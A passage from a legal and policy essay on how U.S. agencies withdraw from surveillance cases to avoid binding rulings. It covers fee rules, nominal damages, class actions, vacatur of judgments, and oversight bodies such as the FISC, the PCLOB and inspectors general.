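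Judge Reeves ruled in August 2026 that no tower dump warrant can satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The locations in the warrants included major highways, some at rush hour, and Reeves thought the warrants could produce tens of thousands of records. He accepted that the decision might frustrate some criminal investigations.

The Justice Department appealed to the Fifth Circuit in September. On 30 November, the day its written argument was due, the department asked the court to dismiss the appeal, saying only that the government "has determined not to proceed", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ abruptly waves white flag on mass spying tool* (2026). Seamus Hughes, a researcher who tracks federal court filings, had drawn attention to the request.

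The government lost this case and cannot have the warrants it wanted. Defence lawyers elsewhere can still quote Reeves's opinion, but other courts need not follow it, and Raw Story notes that some judges have approved tower dumps. FBI agents in other states can still request them.

The government may have stopped because it expected to lose in the Fifth Circuit. In 2024 that court held that geofence warrants, which make a company search its users' location records for phones near a crime scene, are unconstitutional. Techdirt thought it highly unlikely that the same court would accept tower dumps. A defeat would have bound every federal court in the circuit, and the government had good reason to avoid that because it litigates there often. It may also have had a more ordinary reason, such as investigators no longer needing the data. The government gave no reason, and the timing, which is the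 only evidence, fits either explanation.

Objecting to the withdrawal would probably not have helped. During the pandemic, landlords in Texas won a ruling that the federal ban on evictions was unconstitutional. The government appealed, then asked to drop the appeal, and the landlords argued that it was trying to escape a ruling from a higher court. The Fifth Circuit granted the request anyway, under an ordinary rule that lets a party give up its own appeal, and left the lower court's judgment and opinion in place, according to Justia's summary of *Terkel v. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2021). The Mississippi case had no opposing party to object, because police ask for warrants without the other side present and prosecutors had charged nobody on the basis of the data.

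### The robbery case that reached the Supreme Court

Reeves relied partly on a case in which the government could not avoid a ruling so easily. On 20 May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant for Google's Location History, a service that logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres.

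The warrant worked in three steps. Google first gave police anonymized data on the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside that radius. Police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

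Chatrie asked the trial judge to exclude the evidence. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use what police obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant later found invalid. Chatrie pleaded guilty, was sentenced to nearly 12 years in prison, and appealed. A Fourth Circuit panel held that police had not carried out a search. The full court then upheld the conviction in a one-sentence ruling, with its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

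On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained Google Location History data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people reasonably expect their phones' location records to stay private. The Court had already held in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, that police conduct a search when they get seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Location History was more precise than those records, and it let police look back at anyone who had been in a given place.

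The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on police learning a certain amount. The government also argued that users give up their privacy by choosing to share their location with Google. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for what they hand to a business, such as bank records. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to some company's service, so the argument would leave most of it unprotected. Google had also warned some users that their phones would not "work correctly" without the feature. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned instead that the records were Chatrie's own property, even though Google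 stored them.

That ruling applies to every court in the country. The government had good reason to want to win without a binding ruling, but it had little choice. The defendant was serving nearly 12 years and had no reason to drop his appeal without the offer of a shorter sentence, unlike a Facebook page owner who can stop litigating once promised anonymity. To end the case, prosecutors would have had to give up the location evidence and perhaps everything it had led to. According to Alito's dissent, that could include a gun matching the one used in the robbery, nearly $100,000 in cash with the teller's signature on the bands, and a confession. Prosecutors in the Michaud case made a comparable sacrifice to protect classified code, but Google's three steps were public, so prosecutors in this case had no secret to protect.

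Chatrie's case also stayed alive after the practice had ended because a court could still give him relief from his conviction. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own phones, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer warrants of this kind. If Chatrie had been suing only for an order against future geofence warrants to Google, that change would probably have made the case moot. The voluntary cessation rule might not have helped him, because Google had changed its system and the police had not promised to stop.

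Alito accepted that the Court had the power to hear the case but called the opinion advisory. The justices had declined to review the good-faith ruling, which was enough by itself to uphold the conviction, so in his view nothing they wrote could help Chatrie. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could reconsider good faith after reading the opinion. She added that the 1984 decision that created the good-faith exception allows courts to settle the constitutional question first to guide police. Otherwise, judges could admit evidence from a new surveillance tool for years because no court had yet ruled it unconstitutional, without ever deciding whether it was.

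The good-faith exception probably also makes prosecutors more willing to let such cases proceed, since they can lose the legal question and still keep the conviction. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina legal blog NC Criminal Law, concludes that Chatrie will almost certainly get nothing from his victory.

Few defendants get as far as Chatrie. About nine in ten people charged in federal court plead guilty, and most give up the right to contest the evidence when they do. A defendant who pleads guilty can keep that right only if the judge and the prosecutors agree. Prosecutors who want to avoid a surveillance challenge can refuse, or offer a deal as good as McKenzie's. The ruling in Chatrie's case came ten years after Google received its first geofence warrant, and Google had received more than 11,000 in 2020 alone.

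The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held at least its second and third steps invalid, because they let police choose whom to look at more closely without going back to a judge. Police had first asked for more data on all 19 people and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they settled on had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Many other apps still collect location data on their own servers, and NC Criminal Law takes the ruling to mean that police will normally need a valid warrant for it. It is less clear how the ruling applies to searches of other large databases, such as a request for everyone who typed a certain phrase into Google. A face recognition search also checks many innocent people to find one, but the photographs often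 come from public websites or police files, which makes a privacy claim harder to make.

The case is back in the Fourth Circuit, which had set it for argument by October, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). The judges could uphold the conviction on good faith alone, as most of them were willing to do last time. Courts in Virginia would then know that a geofence request is a search, but not whether a warrant like this one can make it lawful.

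## What a withdrawal costs the agency and the person who sued

Prosecutors would have had to risk a robbery conviction and most of the evidence behind it to keep Chatrie's case away from the Supreme Court. An agency that withdraws a summons gives up only one set of records and usually pays nothing to the person who sued. Agencies might be less inclined to withdraw just to avoid a ruling if they lost more by withdrawing. Courts or Congress could make agencies pay the other side's lawyers, let claims for past harm continue, make class actions easier, or stop cancelling rulings that an agency lost. Most of these measures already work better against a city police force than against a federal agency.

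### Who pays the lawyers

In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. In 1976 Congress made an exception for civil rights suits against state and local officials, letting judges award a reasonable fee to the "prevailing party". The Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980 does something similar for suits against federal agencies. But an agency can avoid paying by showing that its position was "substantially justified", and the usual rate is only about $250 an hour.

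Most federal appeals courts once accepted the catalyst theory, under which a plaintiff had prevailed if the lawsuit led the defendant to change its conduct. The Supreme Court rejected the theory by five votes to four in *Buckhannon* in 2001. A West Virginia care home had challenged a rule that its residents must be able to get themselves out of danger, such as a fire, and the state legislature repealed the rule before any judgment. Because no judge had ordered the change, the home got no attorney's fees. Courts have since applied the same test to suits against federal agencies.

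Virginia automatically suspended the licences of drivers who did not pay court debts. One of them, Damian Stinnie, lived partly on food stamps and sometimes slept in a car. In December 2018 a judge found that the drivers would probably win their lawsuit and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until trial. *Civil Rights Attorney’s Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that the head of the motor vehicle department then urged lawmakers to repeal the suspension law, telling them that this would end the lawsuit and save the department "costly legal fees". They repealed it in April 2020, and both sides agreed that the case was moot.

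The drivers in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) had driven legally for 16 months under a judge's order before their case ended without a final ruling. Ten appeals courts had held that plaintiffs in this position could sometimes recover legal fees, but seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that they never can. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff prevails only when a court conclusively resolves a claim and its own order makes the change last. A plaintiff can still qualify for fees through a consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce.

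That exception is probably Doe's best hope of recovering the $92,984.18 that the lawyers in the Montco case asked for. DHS withdrew before any ruling, so Doe needs Judge Kang's approval of the agreement to count as something like a consent decree. The three Meta users whose case ended in a plain dismissal cannot make that argument. The foreign students who won temporary orders in 2025 will be in the same position as the Virginia drivers if their cases end as moot, which gives the government another reason to argue that the cases are moot.

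Stinnie's lawyers warned that governments would moot cases to avoid paying. Roberts called this speculative, because a claim for damages survives a withdrawal and a defendant who stops voluntarily has to meet a strict test. But people can rarely sue a federal agency for damages, and plaintiffs like Doe who agree to drop the case never reach the strict test. Roberts was also not persuaded by a survey of public interest organisations on the effects of *Buckhannon*, and those organisations do have a stake in the answer. The Virginia official's advice to lawmakers was better evidence. Even if he meant only the department's own legal bills, it shows that he wanted the law repealed partly to end the lawsuit.

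Congress has undone *Buckhannon* for one type of case. Since 2007, people who sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act can recover fees if the agency voluntarily changes its position. Roberts cited this as proof that Congress knows how to write such a rule. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that Congress had only been repairing the damage *Buckhannon* did to these cases, and that the repair was no evidence of how to read the older civil rights law.

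The two rules produce an odd result for surveillance. Someone who sues to find out how a federal agency uses face recognition can recover fees if the agency then releases the documents, but someone who sues to stop the agency from using it cannot recover fees if the agency then switches it off.

Congress could remove the difference by copying the 2007 wording into the other two fee laws. The free speech organisation FIRE asks Congress to act on *Lackey* in its essay *The Supreme Court made your rights harder to defend* (2025). But two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would make fees harder to get. The *Stop Serial Litigation Act of 2026* would cap awards in disputes that agencies decide themselves. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the *Fixing Egregiously Expensive Suits Act of 2026* would cap awards in lawsuits at $200,000 and allow them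 only to people with a direct monetary interest. Doe would presumably get nothing under it, because he or she wanted anonymity rather than money. An earlier bill, the *Litigation Reimbursement Act*, would make awards compulsory in civil cases. All three will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

Even having to pay a full fee would probably not stop an agency from withdrawing. In the 1,000-demand example, an agency with a 30% chance of losing should still withdraw unless the fee is worth more to it than about 423 demands, assuming it would owe the same fee if it fought and lost. A fee the size of Doe's request would deter withdrawal only if the agency valued each demand at less than about $220. Fees would matter more to the opposing lawyers. If an agency that withdrew had to pay for the 162 hours that went into the Montco case, the same lawyers could afford to take the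 next one.

### Suing for a dollar

In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for state and local officials to moot a case. Campus police at Georgia Gwinnett, a public college, had stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from talking about his Christian faith on an outdoor plaza. He got a permit for one of the college's two small speech zones, and they stopped him there too. When he sued, the college changed its policy, and two lower courts held that the case was moot.

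The Supreme Court revived Uzuegbunam's lawsuit by eight votes to one because he had also asked for nominal damages, a token sum, often a dollar, awarded to recognise a violation rather than compensate for a loss. Changing the college's policy could not undo what its police had already done. The justices relied on old trespass cases in which landowners sued for a token sum to establish their boundaries.

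Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed, but added that a defendant should be able to end such a case by accepting a judgment for the token sum, without a ruling on whether it broke the law. *Mooting Unilateral Mootness* recounts that the college tried this when the case returned to the trial judge, who refused to allow it. In 2022 the college settled for more than $800,000, including legal fees. If other judges follow Kavanaugh, a government could pay a dollar to avoid a precedent. It might also owe legal fees, because a plaintiff who wins a dollar counts as a prevailing party, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the reasonable fee for such a small win is often nothing.

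A person whom a city's cameras scanned unlawfully could therefore ask for one dollar in damages in the first complaint, and the city could not end the case by switching the cameras off. The plaintiff would have to show that the city's own policy caused the violation, which should be easy if the city bought the cameras. State police forces are better protected because states are immune from these claims. The plaintiff would have to sue individual officers, who are usually immune too.

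Federal immunity bars most claims for money damages. The law that lets people sue agencies for orders and declarations excludes them. There is a narrow exception for the statutes that protect stored messages and customer records. Since 2001, people have been able to sue the United States for at least $10,000 if officials wilfully violate those statutes. That might help someone whose data a company handed over in response to a summons that officials knew was unlawful, but it would not help Doe, because Meta disclosed nothing.

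Some people have sued federal officers personally, with mixed results. Several Muslim men said that FBI agents had put or kept them on the No Fly List because they refused to inform on their communities. More than a year after they sued, DHS told them that they could fly, which ended their request for an injunction but not their claims for damages against the agents. In 2020 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 allows such claims, but four years later an appeals court ruled that these agents were immune. The men got no money, but their damages claims kept the case going after the government let them fly, and it produced a binding ruling on religious freedom claims.

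To go further, Congress would have to give up more of the government's immunity. It could let people recover a small fixed sum for any unlawful demand or watchlisting, even without proof of loss. That would cost the Treasury little, but each claim would keep a case from becoming moot when the agency withdraws.

### Class actions after Trump v. CASA

A certified class action can continue after the first plaintiff's claim ends, so an agency has a reason to satisfy that plaintiff before the judge certifies the class. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a company cannot end a proposed class action with an offer that the plaintiff rejects. Appeals courts still disagree about other methods, such as depositing the money directly in the plaintiff's bank account. Removing someone from a watchlist is more like the deposit, because the government can do it without the traveller's consent. Lawyers who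 expect the government to do this should ask for certification when they file the complaint.

Class actions became more important in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA*. Single judges had been issuing universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. The Court held, six to three, that judges probably lack this power and may block a policy only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The case arose from President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Within two weeks of the decision, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them. The Supreme Court did not decide whether judges may still set aside an agency's rule for everyone under administrative law.

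*CASA* may lead agencies to withdraw from fewer individual lawsuits. If ICE loses to one foreign student, it can now obey that order and continue the same practice against the rest, so a defeat restricts it much less than it did in May 2025. A ruling for a class can still protect thousands of people at once, so an agency will probably be quicker to back down when a plaintiff asks to represent a class.

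Immigration law bars lower courts from blocking the operation of certain enforcement provisions for a whole class. Those provisions include Section 1225(d), which DHS has used for some of its subpoenas to technology companies, so DHS could argue that lower courts may not protect a class of users against those subpoenas. The bar does not cover the customs statute from the Montco case. It does not protect city police either, and the people scanned by a camera that scans everyone in a street are an obvious class.

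Even a certified class action may not survive if the agency abandons the whole policy, as non-citizens in the US armed forces discovered. They can become American citizens early if the military certifies that they have served honourably. The Department of Defense used to issue these certifications during basic training, but in 2017 it began to require 180 days of active duty, or a year in the reserves. A class of service members sued and won in 2020. The department appealed, then rescinded the policy in 2021, and for three years told the court that it was considering a new one.

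In *Ange Samma v. DOD*, Judge Henderson (2025) held for the D.C. Circuit that the case was moot because the class, defined as people subject to the 2017 policy, was now "empty". A broader definition, such as everyone subject to any minimum period of service, might have kept the case from becoming moot. This is a milder problem than a withdrawal for one plaintiff, because the department had at least stopped the practice for everyone. But the court then cancelled the judgment the class had won.

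### Cancelling a ruling the agency lost

When a case becomes moot on appeal, the higher court often cancels the ruling below, a step called Munsingwear vacatur. The name comes from a 1950 case in which the government had accused the clothing company Munsingwear of breaking price controls. The government lost and appealed, but price controls on the goods ended before the appeals court could decide. The first ruling stayed in force and defeated the government's remaining claim for damages. The Supreme Court said the government should have asked for the ruling to be cancelled, since its appeal could no longer be decided.

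The Court limited this in 1994 in *Bancorp*, a bankruptcy case. A party that loses and then settles cannot normally have the ruling cancelled, because it chose to give up its appeal. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that rulings are valuable to the whole legal community and do not belong to the parties. But he left open whether the same limit applies when the federal government ends a case by repealing its own regulation.

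An agency that loses and then rescinds its policy seems to have made much the same choice. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the service members' judgment anyway, because it saw no sign that the department was trying to escape the appeal. The department had argued that the case was still live, since it wanted to be free to impose a new waiting period. But an agency with worse motives would have got the same benefit if it hid them well. Henderson also held that the voluntary cessation rule applies only when something suggests manipulation. That is hard to reconcile with *Fikre*, where the justices asked what the government would do next, not why it had stopped.

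How an agency withdraws therefore affects whether the ruling against it stays in force. When the Justice Department dropped its appeal over tower dumps in Mississippi, Judge Reeves's ruling stood. The Department of Defense instead abandoned its policy while its appeal was still open, and the ruling against it was cancelled. Lawyers can still quote a cancelled opinion for its reasoning, but it no longer binds anyone.

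Cancellation can also help the person who sued. In 2020 a Michigan gun shop would not accept Donald Roberts's state pistol licence when he tried to buy a shotgun. The ATF, the federal firearms agency, had told dealers to stop accepting these licences in place of a federal background check. Roberts sued, and in 2024 a judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. In May 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of gun rules, the ATF told dealers to accept Michigan licences again.

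Chief Judge Sutton held for the Sixth Circuit in *Gun Owners of America, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* (2025) that the case was moot, partly because Roberts had sued only for orders about the future, not for damages. The court also vacated the ruling the ATF had won, so Roberts can sue again if the old policy returns. The ATF had changed course just after winning and said it had been wrong, which makes a tactical motive unlikely. But the court also relied on a presumption that governments will not resume what they have stopped, 19 months after *Fikre* had made that presumption hard to defend.

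In *Canceling Appellate Precedent*, law professors Tucker and Risch studied how the Supreme Court uses its power to cancel rulings under *Munsingwear*. They found 140 cases since November 1994 in which the Court had considered doing so. They removed duplicates, 15 cases that the Court had gone on to decide, and one in which two justices had not taken part, then tested four predictions about the period from 2017 to early 2023.

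| Prediction for 2017 onwards | What they found |
|---|---|
| The Court would consider and grant more requests | Many more cases; the share granted rose from 33.9% to 43.4%, not a significant change |
| It would more often cancel rulings written by judges whom Democratic presidents appointed | 48.0% against 39.1% for Republican appointees, not a significant difference |
| It would be inconsistent when neither side disputed that the case was moot | Supported: it cancelled liberal rulings more often |
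| It would more often cancel rulings that favoured progressives | It did, with a chance of roughly 55–60% for liberal rulings and 15% for conservative ones, but the gap dates back to 1994 |

The political gap is large, but the study covers few cases, and labelling a ruling liberal or conservative takes judgment. Many of the recent liberal rulings were against policies of the first Trump administration that the next administration dropped. That would explain some of the rise since 2017 but not a gap that began in 1994. Lisa Tucker's husband was a lead lawyer in the voting case that the article uses as its main example. The article covers only the Supreme Court, so it cannot show how often lower courts cancel rulings.

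Who asks for a ruling to be cancelled matters more to strategic mooting than politics does. Tucker and Risch report that in 12 of the 13 cases since 2021, the party that had lost in the lower court, usually a government, relied on *Munsingwear*. Local police have benefited too. The Illinois property owners whose case the government cited in *Fikre* had won an appeals court ruling that police who seize a car must offer some prompt way to contest it. The Supreme Court cancelled that ruling after Chicago's police had returned the cars. The city had not argued that the case was moot until the justices raised the point at the hearing.

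Judges could change this without a new statute. They could treat a government's repeal of its own policy like the settlement in *Bancorp* and leave the ruling in force, unless something outside the government's control ended the dispute.

### Whether agencies would fight instead

The main reason not to penalize withdrawals, given by the majority in *Buckhannon*, is that a defendant who would owe fees for changing its conduct may decide not to change it, even when the conduct is lawful and the change would be an improvement. Refusing to vacate a judgment after a withdrawal may discourage change in the same way. If the Department of Defense had known that the 2020 judgment would survive, it might have kept its policy and pursued the appeal to a ruling.

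If agencies defended more of these cases instead of withdrawing, people who want courts to make rules would welcome it. But a traveller on the No Fly List would have to stay on it during the case, and might then lose.

Higher fees would mostly bring to judgment the cases that agencies expect to win. In the example of 1,000 demands, an agency with a 5% chance of losing would fight at a much lower fee than one with a 30% chance. Many of the new precedents would therefore uphold the surveillance. Agencies would still withdraw when sued over the doubtful practices that worry critics most, although the plaintiffs' lawyers would at least get paid.

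Charging agencies more the later they withdraw would avoid some of this, because they could still back down cheaply at the start. English courts do something similar. The loser normally pays the winner's costs, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that claimants who get everything they asked for in a settlement should usually recover their costs. Claimants normally have to write to the public body before they sue, so a council that gives way on receiving the letter owes little or nothing.

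California offers an American model. In 2004, its Supreme Court kept the catalyst theory for suits under state law, provided that the claim had merit and the plaintiff had first made a reasonable attempt to settle. A California police force that drops a face recognition program just before a hearing may therefore have to pay the other side's legal fees. If the same rule applied to federal agencies, DHS would have had to pay the plaintiff's legal fees for the three months it spent defending the Montco summonses. The rule would need an exception for people like Doe, who had only ten days to get to court and little time to try to settle first.

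## Oversight that does not need a lawsuit

Even a generous fee rule helps only people who know an agency is watching them and who find a lawyer in time. Some scholars would therefore rely less on lawsuits and more on bodies that can examine a surveillance program without a complaint. A judge can review the surveillance before it starts, an inspector can open an inquiry after reading a newspaper story, and a city council can refuse to buy the cameras. None of them has to stop because the police deleted one name from a watchlist. But governments can weaken these bodies in other ways. Within about a week in January 2025, President Trump fired three of the four members of the federal surveillance watchdog and about 17 inspectors general.

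### The case for judging whole programs

Daphna Renan, a Harvard law professor, argues in *The Fourth Amendment as Administrative Governance* (2016) that constitutional law treats surveillance as a series of individual searches, while agencies increasingly run it as a continuous program. A judge asks whether officers had a good reason to search one suspect, but that question doesn't cover the agency's own routines, which mostly determine how far the program reaches. Renan would fill this gap with administrative law, the rules on how agencies make and justify policy. Moharam's No Fly List case is an example, since it ended when the government cancelled one order without changing its criteria.

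*Democratic Policing* (Friedman and Ponomarenko, 2015) argues that police and surveillance agencies threaten liberty more than any other part of government and are the least regulated. Legislatures pass few laws about what police may do, and departments rarely publish their internal rules. *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, a later chapter by Ponomarenko and Friedman, contrasts "back-end" accountability, which starts after something has gone wrong, with "front-end" accountability, in which the public helps to write the rules beforehand. Withdrawal before a ruling is a problem for back-end accountability. If police need public permission before they scan crowds, it matters less whether any one person's lawsuit survives.

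Christopher Slobogin's *Policing as Administration* is about what he calls "panvasive" practices, which reach large numbers of people, most of them innocent. He wants courts to check that a statute authorises the practice and that police apply it evenhandedly, whether or not it counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In the Norfolk licence plate case, the city won because the judge found that its cameras did not amount to a search. Under this approach, the judge would still have had to ask who authorised the cameras and whether the police had spread them fairly between neighbourhoods. Slobogin thinks police escaped these requirements, which bind most other officials, largely by accident.

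None of these scholars wants to abolish judicial review, and Slobogin would give judges more to do. Fidler (2018), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, explains why they think judicial review is not enough on its own. Courts consider only the facts and parties before them, and judges often don't know how the technology works or can't find out. But public rules do not guarantee less surveillance. Voters may want more of it, and a council that approves face recognition has met Friedman and Ponomarenko's main demand.

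The alternatives differ in what can stop them:

| Form of oversight | Can an agency end it by withdrawing? | Other ways to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence court | It can withdraw one request, but not the yearly review | Keep facts from the judges |
| Federal privacy board | No | Fire members or leave seats empty |
| Inspectors general | No | Fire them or hold back their money |
| European data protection regulators | No | Classify the work as national security |
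| Council votes before purchase | No | Borrow another body's tool, or loosen the rule |
| German complaint against a statute | Not by exempting one person | Pass a similar statute |
| European Court of Human Rights | Only if the court agrees | Ignore the judgment |

### A judge's approval in advance

Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. The Chief Justice chooses its judges from existing federal judges, so the president cannot fire them. When the government wants to watch a particular person inside the United States, a judge reviews its application. Under section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, the judges review the agencies' rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the messages they collect, normally once a year, but do not approve individual targets.

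That yearly review is close to what Renan asks for. In *The FISC's Stealth Administrative Law* (2016), she shows that the court has increasingly used such internal rules to decide whether surveillance is reasonable, and she thinks this is good in many respects.

Yearly court review also works well when an agency withdraws a practice. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had been searching for Americans in data where the rules barred such searches. Judge Rosemary Collyer delayed the yearly approval. The following spring the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, the practice that had caused much of the trouble. In an ordinary lawsuit its lawyers might then have argued that the case was moot, but Collyer still had to decide whether the rest of the program was lawful. Her opinion, which the government later published, described the violations.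 Congress then required the government to notify it before resuming the practice.

But the judges depend on the government for their facts. Collyer learned of the improper searches because the government reported them, and she criticised the delay. Usually nobody argues the other side. From 2006 the court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but it published no opinion explaining why the statute allowed this until after Edward Snowden's leak in 2013. The Second Circuit, which heard lawyers for both sides, ruled that the statute did not allow it. Congress has since told the judges to consider appointing an outside lawyer in cases that raise new questions.

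The government can also withdraw a single application that is going badly. In October 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively after the judges or their staff raised questions. The review therefore has some force, even though an approval rate of over 99% makes the court look like a rubber stamp. But because applications can be changed or withdrawn, many disagreements end in private, without a refusal that anyone could cite.

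People under surveillance get little from this directly. TechFreedom's *SCOTUS Should Curb Use of State Secrets Privilege in Surveillance Lawsuits* describes a brief that called the chance to challenge surveillance in this court "illusory". Ordinary magistrates can also refuse warrants, as one did with the tower dumps in Mississippi. But investigators can sometimes turn to a demand that needs no judge, as they did after the refusal in Minnesota.

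An expiry date puts a similar burden on the government, which needs a vote of Congress to keep the power. Section 702 was due to lapse on 20 April 2026. In early June, senators were still negotiating an extension, according to *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### The privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to conduct its business. Its members and staff can read classified files, so the board can review a program without a plaintiff, proof of standing or a leak. In January 2014 it concluded, by three votes to two, that the phone records program had no valid basis in the statute, 16 months before the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion. But the board can only advise, and the government kept collecting the records.

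On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed the board's three Democratic members and told them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused and sued. Their complaint alleged that the only purpose of removing them was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. One Republican member, Beth Williams, remained.

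Their case came before Walton, the former presiding judge of the surveillance court. The board's statute does not expressly protect members from removal, but Walton held in May 2025 that Congress had implied this protection by making the board independent. He ordered both men reinstated. On 1 July three judges of the D.C. Circuit (2025) paused the order. They thought the president would probably win because he can remove officials of this rank unless a statute clearly says otherwise. The court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

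On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect offices that hold no executive power. It said that an agency exercises such power when it executes a law against private parties, as the commission does by making rules and suing companies. The privacy board does neither, so its members have a respectable argument that the ruling does not apply to them. They would still have to persuade judges that Congress protected them from removal even though the statute does not say so.

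In November 2026 that appeal was still undecided. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) urged the judges to side with the members. Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that the D.C. Circuit was also weighing removals from two small government boards that month.

A complete victory for the plaintiffs would no longer restore the quorum. Felten's term expired in January 2025 and he could stay on for at most a year afterward, so only LeBlanc, whose term runs to January 2028, could return. He and Williams would make two members, and a quorum would require the president to nominate a third and the Senate to confirm them. The delay has helped the government much as withdrawing helps an agency, because the plaintiffs can no longer win most of what they could have won earlier.

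The firings were new, but the board had been short of members before. In 2017 it was also down to one member, with about eight staff, and The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) traces earlier gaps to disputes over appointments under Presidents Bush and Obama. In October 2024 the board adopted a policy that lets its staff keep working during future gaps. Williams has explained that the staff may publish reports as long as one member remains.

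The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a report on section 702 in April 2026. It found that the power provides valuable intelligence and that recent reforms have improved compliance. The staff also worried that the FBI now searches the data for Americans too rarely, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Those searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the report "a BethCLOB report", referring to Beth Williams, the board's only member.

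Laperruque's joke is a little unfair to the staff, who could be right that some agents have become too cautious. But the report lacks a published disagreement. In 2023 a full board recommended, by three votes to two, that the surveillance court approve searches for Americans, and Williams was one of the two who voted against. Readers could compare both arguments then, but in 2026 no member was left to write the opposing argument.

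The staff are still willing to criticise the agencies. A later report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and clarity and has little effect on where resources go, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. As summarised there, the criticism concerns how well the process works, not whether the FBI invades people's privacy.

### Inspectors general

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who can open an inquiry without a complaint, obtain the agency's documents and report to Congress. Inspectors general can recommend changes but not order them. For example, an inspector general finished the 2017 report on customs summonses after Twitter had dropped its lawsuit, but DHS later resumed sending the summonses.

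In 2023 the DHS inspector general reported that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had bought phone location records from commercial brokers without following the department's privacy rules. ICE said it had stopped buying the records, but in 2025 it bought access to such data again. No court could have enforced ICE's statement, because ICE had made no promise to a court.

Congress tried to protect inspectors general by requiring the president to give it 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing one. In January 2025 the president fired about 17 of them by email without doing so. Hendrix (2025) remarks in *Watching the Watchers* that the privacy board's losses were easy to miss amid such firings. Eight of the fired inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that the firings had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly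 because the president could give notice and fire them again a month later.

That ruling did not reinstate anyone, and *Slaughter* has since made reinstatement less likely. The notice rule may survive, because *Slaughter* concerned limits on the reasons for removal, but the rule can only delay a removal. The inspectors at DHS and the Justice Department, whose work matters most for the cases described here, kept their jobs in the January firings. But they now know how little the notice rule would protect them, and that probably affects what they choose to investigate.

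Inspectors also depend on funding that can be withheld. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors across the government, and many inspectors' websites, where people could read reports and submit tips, went offline. The office released part of the money after Republican senators objected. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026), which tracks weakened oversight in the executive branch, was still receiving updates in September 2026.

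### Regulators that can give orders

Unlike American inspectors, European data protection authorities can order a police force to delete data and, in some countries, fine it. In 2020, after press reports, Sweden's authority investigated whether police had used Clearview AI. It found that some officers had run searches without permission. The searches had already stopped, so an American court might well have found nothing left to decide, but in February 2021 the Swedish authority still fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. It also ordered them to train their staff, notify the people concerned where secrecy rules allowed, and make sure as far as possible that Clearview deleted the pictures.

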